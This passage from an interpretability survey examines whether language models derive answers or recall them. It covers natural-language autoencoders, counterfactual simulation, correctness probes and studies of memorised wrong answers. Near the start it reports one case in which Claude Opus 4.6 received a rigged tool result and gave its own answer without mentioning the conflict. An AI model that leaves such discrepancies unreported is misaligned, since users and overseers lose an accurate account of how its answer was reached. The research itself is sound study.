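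An NLA is therefore most useful as a source of hypotheses. In one case, a user gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a programming tool, which researchers had rigged to return 492. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that result. An attribution graph supported this. Features for numbers ending in 91 were already active while Claude read the problem, and they outweighed the features for 92 that came from the tool.

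Researchers can also test a description by editing it. They run the original and edited versions through the reconstructor and add the difference between the two results to the model's activation. When Opus 4.6 was about to write a line ending in "rabbit", changing the rabbit to a mouse in the description made the model end the line with "mouse" or "house" about half the time.

That edit included the new ending, "mouse", so it might only have made that word more likely. Another test avoids this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, but the user asked for an odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, and the resulting change to the activations made the model give odd numbers more often than a random change did. This is good evidence that the descriptions captured something that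 affected the answer.

### Competition problems answered at once

Intermediate results in a calculation are a harder test, because the description has to get particular numbers right. In 2026, other researchers tested publicly released NLAs for Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B on about 900 school competition problems. The models had to answer immediately. The verbalizer described the activation at the last position before the answer, taken from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model. Claude Opus 4.7 graded the descriptions.

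The reconstructions were poor. For Qwen, a single fixed vector was closer to most of the real activations than the NLA's reconstructions were. Much of this came from one constant error, and correcting it made more than three quarters of the reconstructions closer than the fixed vector. But when the researchers changed the key number in a problem, for example from 24 cents to 25, Qwen's NLA captured almost none of the difference, so it is unlikely to reveal the steps of a calculation.

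The NLAs for Gemma and Llama were better, and some of their descriptions contained hints of a method. For a problem about finding the slope of the line through (6, 9) and (-1, -5), the description of Gemma's activation included the slope formula, the intermediate value 14/7 and the answer, 2. Such clear cases were rare, and most descriptions mixed relevant and irrelevant numbers.

A more typical case is the problem "How many diagonals does a convex octagon have?" Gemma correctly answered 20, and the description gave the general formula, n(n − 3)/2. With n = 8, the intermediate values are 5 and 40, but neither appeared. Gemma might have used the formula, or it might have retrieved the answer from memory and the formula along with it. Gemma could evaluate the formula when given it directly, and the formula appeared in the descriptions one layer before the answer. Both facts are weak evidence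 that Gemma used it. But a description from a slightly earlier layer described the number of diagonals as "a known mathematical fact".

Other descriptions suggested informed guessing. Gemma sometimes seemed to narrow the answer to a few candidates, such as 1, 3, 7 and 9 for the last digit of a power of 3, and then pick one. If the pick is right, the answer is partly derived and partly lucky. The researchers were cautious about these cases because finding the guess in the description takes a good deal of interpretation.

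The more basic worry is that a verbalizer could recover the problem and the likely answer from the activation and make up the steps between them. The real descriptions didn't produce better reconstructions than made-up ones plausibly could. A related tool, which answers questions about activations, wrote out a solution when given activations from the text of a problem, even if the model under study had got the problem completely wrong.

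Wrong answers should make made-up steps easier to detect, because the description has to account for a particular mistake. Only about 3% of the descriptions of wrong answers hinted at a particular mistake. In the best example, the problem was to find the smallest n for which 2<sup>n</sup> + 1 and 2<sup>n</sup> − 1 are both composite (not prime). The answer is 6, but Gemma gave 561. According to the description, Gemma was looking for a Carmichael number, a composite number that passes a common test for primes, and 561 is the smallest of these. When the researchers edited this out of the description and added the resulting difference to Gemma's activation, Gemma answered 6.

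The correction is less impressive because it may not have depended on finding the right mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 could also guess the mistake from the problem and the wrong answer alone. In a test of the same kind of correction on 65 promising problems, edits based on a problem's own description corrected 11, and edits taken from a randomly chosen other problem corrected 10. Disturbing the activation was often enough to make Gemma give the right answer, whatever the description said.

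## Judging a single answer

Llama 3.1 8B probably derives most of its sums of numbers up to 100, but it may have memorized a particular one, such as "50 + 50 = 100", because it appeared often in training. The four-part definition of derivation applies to a range of questions. To apply it to one answer, researchers have to show that the model has a method that meets the definition over a range that includes the question, and that the model used this method to produce that answer.

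Average results over many texts can't show how a model produced a single answer. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (2026) compares a model's activations on documents from its training data with its activations on other documents. A difference suggests that the model processes familiar text differently on average, but not whether it relied on memory in any one reply.

### Derived or not, correct or not

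A derived answer can be wrong, and a correct answer may not be derived, so there are four combinations:

| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Derived | The modular addition network answers 100 + 50 with 37 | Llama 3.1 8B adds correctly in a question about months, then names the wrong month |
| Not derived | A model says that Barack Obama taught law in Chicago because it associates him with the city | A model says that Obama was born in Chicago for the same reason |

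The wrong month counts as derived if it still depended on the sum and the model made a mistake only when converting the sum to a month. The two statements about Obama are adapted from *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025). (The statement the paper treats as true is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he taught there and studied elsewhere.) Neither question needs an intermediate result, so recall is a good way to answer both. But an association between Obama and Chicago gives the right answer to only one of them.

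Errors that come from an association with the subject are hard to detect from a model's internal states. Cheang and colleagues gave Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 factual questions. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they attributed the error to an association with the subject. Existing detection methods separated Llama's other errors from its correct answers quite well, with an AUC-ROC of 0.86 to 0.93, but scored only 0.48 to 0.69 on errors due to association.

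Some of the similarity between these errors and correct answers comes from how the researchers sorted them. However, damaging the activations at the subject's name, which played no part in the sorting, affected both kinds of answer similarly. The activations seem to show mainly whether the model is recalling something, and much less whether what it recalls is true.

### Counterfactual simulation

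Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, developed a test that produces a score for each answer. They studied Llama 3 8B Instruct on five tasks, each with at least one key variable that earlier research had identified:

- **Names:** Give the name that appears only once in a sentence such as "William and Elizabeth were working at the school. William decided to give a computer to". The key variable is whether that name came first or second.
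- **Prices:** Decide whether a price falls within a range. The key variables are whether it is above the lower limit and whether it is below the upper one.
- **Cities:** Name the country that a city is in. The key variable is the country.
- **Exams:** Answer multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The key variable is the position of the chosen option.
- **Harry Potter:** Pretend not to know the Harry Potter books when asked which book a passage comes from. The key variable is whether to withhold the answer.

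The researchers first collected a verified set of questions that the model had answered correctly, and used DAS to find the directions that carry each key variable. They could then test an answer to a new question by counterfactual simulation. Suppose the new question is about the Chinese poets Li Qingzhao and Ouyang Xiu, named in that order, and Li Qingzhao decides to give someone a computer. The correct answer is Ouyang Xiu, the second name.

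1. Run the model on the new question and save the part of its activations that should carry "second".
2. Choose a verified question whose answer is the first name, such as one in which Elizabeth and William are at the school and William gives away the computer. The answer is Elizabeth.
3. Insert the saved part into the run on the verified question. If it carries "second" in the usual form, the model should now answer "William".
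4. Repeat this with other verified questions.

The score is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of these patches, calculated for one new question instead of a whole task.

William's name doesn't appear in the new question, so the model can't copy it from there. The check also doesn't require an answer key, because the researchers can take the expected position from the model's own answer to the new question.

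Value probing takes less compute than counterfactual simulation, which needs several runs per answer. A linear classifier learns to predict the key variable from the directions that carry it, and the score is the probability it gives to the most likely value. If it gives "first" 51% and "second" 49%, the model may have lost track of the names. Unlike an ordinary correctness probe, this classifier needs no examples of wrong answers.

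### Results on altered questions

Huang and colleagues tested these methods on equal numbers of correct and wrong answers. On questions like those in the verified set, counterfactual simulation was clearly the best method for names and slightly better than the others for cities. On prices, an ordinary probe at the last position of the prompt did better, scoring 0.955 to counterfactual simulation's 0.907.

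They then altered the questions in ways that should not affect the method of solution. These are the AUC-ROC scores:

| Task and change | Output confidence | Ordinary probe | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new currency symbol | 0.631 | 0.627 | 0.777 | 0.856 |
| Prices, typing errors | 0.777 | 0.840 | 0.870 | 0.875 |
| Names, another language | 0.767 | 0.607 | 0.611 | 0.997 |
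| Names, reworded | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.805 | 0.815 |
| Cities, another language | 0.908 | 0.808 | 0.691 | 0.939 |
| Cities, different examples in the prompt | 0.739 | 0.858 | 0.652 | 0.931 |
| Exams, new option symbols | 0.761 | 0.784 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Exams, a distracting extra option | 0.770 | 0.694 | 0.774 | 0.810 |
| Harry Potter, longer passages | 0.931 | 0.830 | 0.846 | 0.860 |
| Harry Potter, reworded | 0.739 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.772 |

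The confidence column shows the best of four versions for each row. This gives confidence an advantage, since nobody would know in advance which version to use. Counterfactual simulation still has the highest score in eight rows, though its lead over value probing is negligible in two of them. The most striking result is for names in another language, where counterfactual simulation separated the correct answers from the wrong ones almost perfectly. Changing the names to those of Chinese poets had lowered the model's accuracy from 98% to 83%.

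There was no clear gain on the exam questions. On the unaltered exams, counterfactual simulation scored 0.785, slightly below confidence at 0.810. Huang and colleagues suggest that this is because the 57 subjects have only the multiple-choice format in common. Selecting the position of the chosen option is the last step in answering a question about algebra or international law, and it doesn't show how the model chose that option.

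### What a high score shows

Counterfactual simulation can test only mechanisms that researchers already know, and they usually choose which ones to look for based on their own ideas about how to do the task. If the model answers an unfamiliar question by a different but sound method, the score may be low even though the model derived the answer.

A high score also doesn't show that the model derived its answer, because the method predicts only whether an answer is correct, and a recalled answer can be correct too. The method did very well on cities, where the model just recalls a stored fact.

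The direction of the patch matters too. Moving "second" from the question about the poets into one about Elizabeth and William shows that the activation can have the expected effect there, but not that the model used it to answer the question about the poets. To test that, a researcher could patch in the opposite direction, inserting "first" from a verified question into the question about the poets. If this changes the answer from Ouyang Xiu to Li Qingzhao, the answer depends on the key variable. Both patches together would be good evidence about a single answer, subject to the usual worries about learned directions.

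Even then, the researcher has to know which intermediate results the question requires. If a price is below the lower limit, the model doesn't need to check the upper one, and Huang and colleagues found signs that Llama skips the second check in such cases. A missing result for the upper limit wouldn't be evidence against derivation in that case, but it would be if the price were above the lower limit.

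The score can also mislead about individual answers. With an AUC-ROC of 0.856, a randomly chosen wrong answer will outscore a randomly chosen correct one about 14% of the time.

### Confidence as evidence

A model's confidence, the probability it gives to its answer, is much easier to measure. Confidence often helps predict whether the answer is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model derived the answer. A model can recall "Paris" as the capital of France with near certainty. It can also work through a long calculation, make small errors along the way, and give the right answer a probability of only 0.3.

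Confidence is evidence of derivation only if derived answers tend to be more confident than others:

odds of derivation after seeing a confident answer = odds before × (share of derived answers that are confident ÷ share of other answers that are confident)

Suppose a model derives half of its answers on some task and recalls the other half, and that 60% of the derived answers and 90% of the recalled ones are given with high confidence. A high-confidence answer then has a 40% chance of being derived, down from 50% for all answers, so high confidence is evidence against derivation in this case. Researchers would have to measure both percentages for each task, which would already require some other way to identify derived answers.

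Confidence predicts correctness better in some settings than in others. In the task about cities, the prompt included two example cities. One version of the confidence score had an AUC-ROC of 0.903 when both were in Vietnam, but 0.693 when both were in Suriname. Counterfactual simulation had an AUC-ROC of 0.93 in both cases.

Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar contrast between kinds of question in *The Confidence Manifold*. On questions that invite popular misconceptions, measures based on a model's output scored between 0.44 and 0.64 in four models, while probes on its activations scored between 0.80 and 0.94. A model may be as sure of a misconception it has learned as of a fact. On three more ordinary sets of questions, asking Qwen2 7B whether an answer was true worked about as well as examining its activations.

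### When recall and derivation run together

*Reason to Rote* (2025) gives good reason to doubt that a model always either recalls an answer or derives it, an assumption we make when we ask which one it did. Du, Mondorf and colleagues trained small transformers on data in which 5% of the answers were deliberately wrong. One model learned four-digit addition, and its wrong examples included 3012 + 2473 = 7143 (the correct sum is 5485). Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit, so the model could learn such an answer only by memorizing it.

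Early in training, the model answered even the mislabelled sums correctly, although it had never been trained on their correct answers. It later memorized nearly all the wrong answers it was trained to give, and still got nearly all new sums right.

The researchers applied the logit lens to the mislabelled sums after the model had memorized their wrong answers. At the third of its four layers, the top-scoring token was the correct first digit about half the time and the memorized one only about 10% of the time. At the last layer, it was almost always the memorized digit. The model seems to have worked out much of the correct answer before replacing it.

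Du and colleagues traced part of this change to individual neurons. For 3536 + 4028, the model had memorized 6108 instead of the correct 7564. The most important neuron normally responded strongly to sums between 7,000 and 9,000, among others. Memorization lowered its response to this sum from 2.07 to 0.18 but left its general pattern of responses mostly unchanged.

A second model learned two-step questions about invented people, such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" Adam's mentor is Drew, and Drew has a crush on Helen. When the researchers removed the information about the bridge entity (here, Drew) from the model's activations, the wrong answers it had memorized became less likely, even though memorizing a wrong name doesn't require Drew. The effect was smaller than on correct answers to new questions, but recall was clearly using an intermediate result that derivation requires.

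These models had only four and eight layers, and larger ones may behave differently. The experiment still shows that recall and derivation can run in the same pass, and that recall can depend on part of the derivation. We can see this only because the training answers were wrong. If the model had memorized the correct answer, 5485, recall and addition would have supported the same answer, and the output would not have shown that both were involved.

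In that case, the question of which process caused the output may not have a single answer. Suppose that, without either process, a wrong answer's logit is 3 higher than the correct answer's. If recall and calculation each add 2 to the correct answer's logit, it wins by 1, and removing either process makes the model wrong. If they each add 4, the model still answers correctly when one is removed. This example assumes that the two contributions are separate. If recall uses the bridge entity, as in the second model, disabling the derivation also weakens recall.

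### Predicting correctness without explaining it

Researchers have found many other signals in a model's activations that predict whether its answer will be correct, but such a signal may reveal little about whether the model derived the answer. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) trained a probe on trivia questions, using activations from the end of the question, before the model had written anything. The probe also predicted success on questions about cities and famous people, but it was close to chance on school mathematics problems. It may simply detect whether the model knows the relevant fact. In *LLM Microscope*, Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025) predicted correctness with about 75% accuracy from activations at the first word of the answer, but they didn't test what caused the answers.

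Some studies from 2026 do test causes. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters on a number puzzle. Given 3, 6, 10, 10, 50 and 75, it might have to make 425. One solution is 10 × 50 − 75. A wrong answer might be 6 × 75 − 10 = 440, in which every step is correct but the result isn't the target.

The model writes out its search, including dead ends. By the end of the search, probes predicted with an AUC-ROC of about 0.94 whether the final answer would be correct. The researchers then pushed the model's activations in the direction associated with correct answers, but this did not reliably improve its answers. In one of the better results, it corrected 5 of 256 answers and spoiled 4 others. Directions trained specifically to make correct answers more likely did no better overall.

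Usama and Chang (2026), in *Convergence Without Understanding*, got a similar result with larger models. A probe trained on one model predicted with 66% accuracy whether another would answer correctly, and removing the information it relied on changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the probe had found very little information to remove. Always predicting the more common outcome would have been 62.9% accurate.

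Cho and colleagues had more success on questions about misconceptions. Pushing Qwen2 7B's activations one way along the probe's direction lowered its error rate from 56% to 52%, and pushing them the other way raised it to 61%. Pushing them along a random direction changed it by less than one percentage point. So the probe's direction affects whether the model's answers are true, but the experiment doesn't show how the model arrives at any of them.

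*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) describes activations that predict which mistakes a model can correct, even when its behaviour gives almost no clue. The paper raises the question of whether these activations help cause the model to notice an error, which is separate from how the model arrived at its first answer.

*Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) comes closer to judging how a model produced a particular piece of reasoning. The method builds an attribution graph for each written step, and a classifier uses the graph's structure to predict whether the step is correct. But the classifier's training labels only mark steps as correct or incorrect, so a correctly recalled step and a correctly derived one get the same label. To learn the difference, it would need examples that researchers had already labeled by how the model produced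 them.
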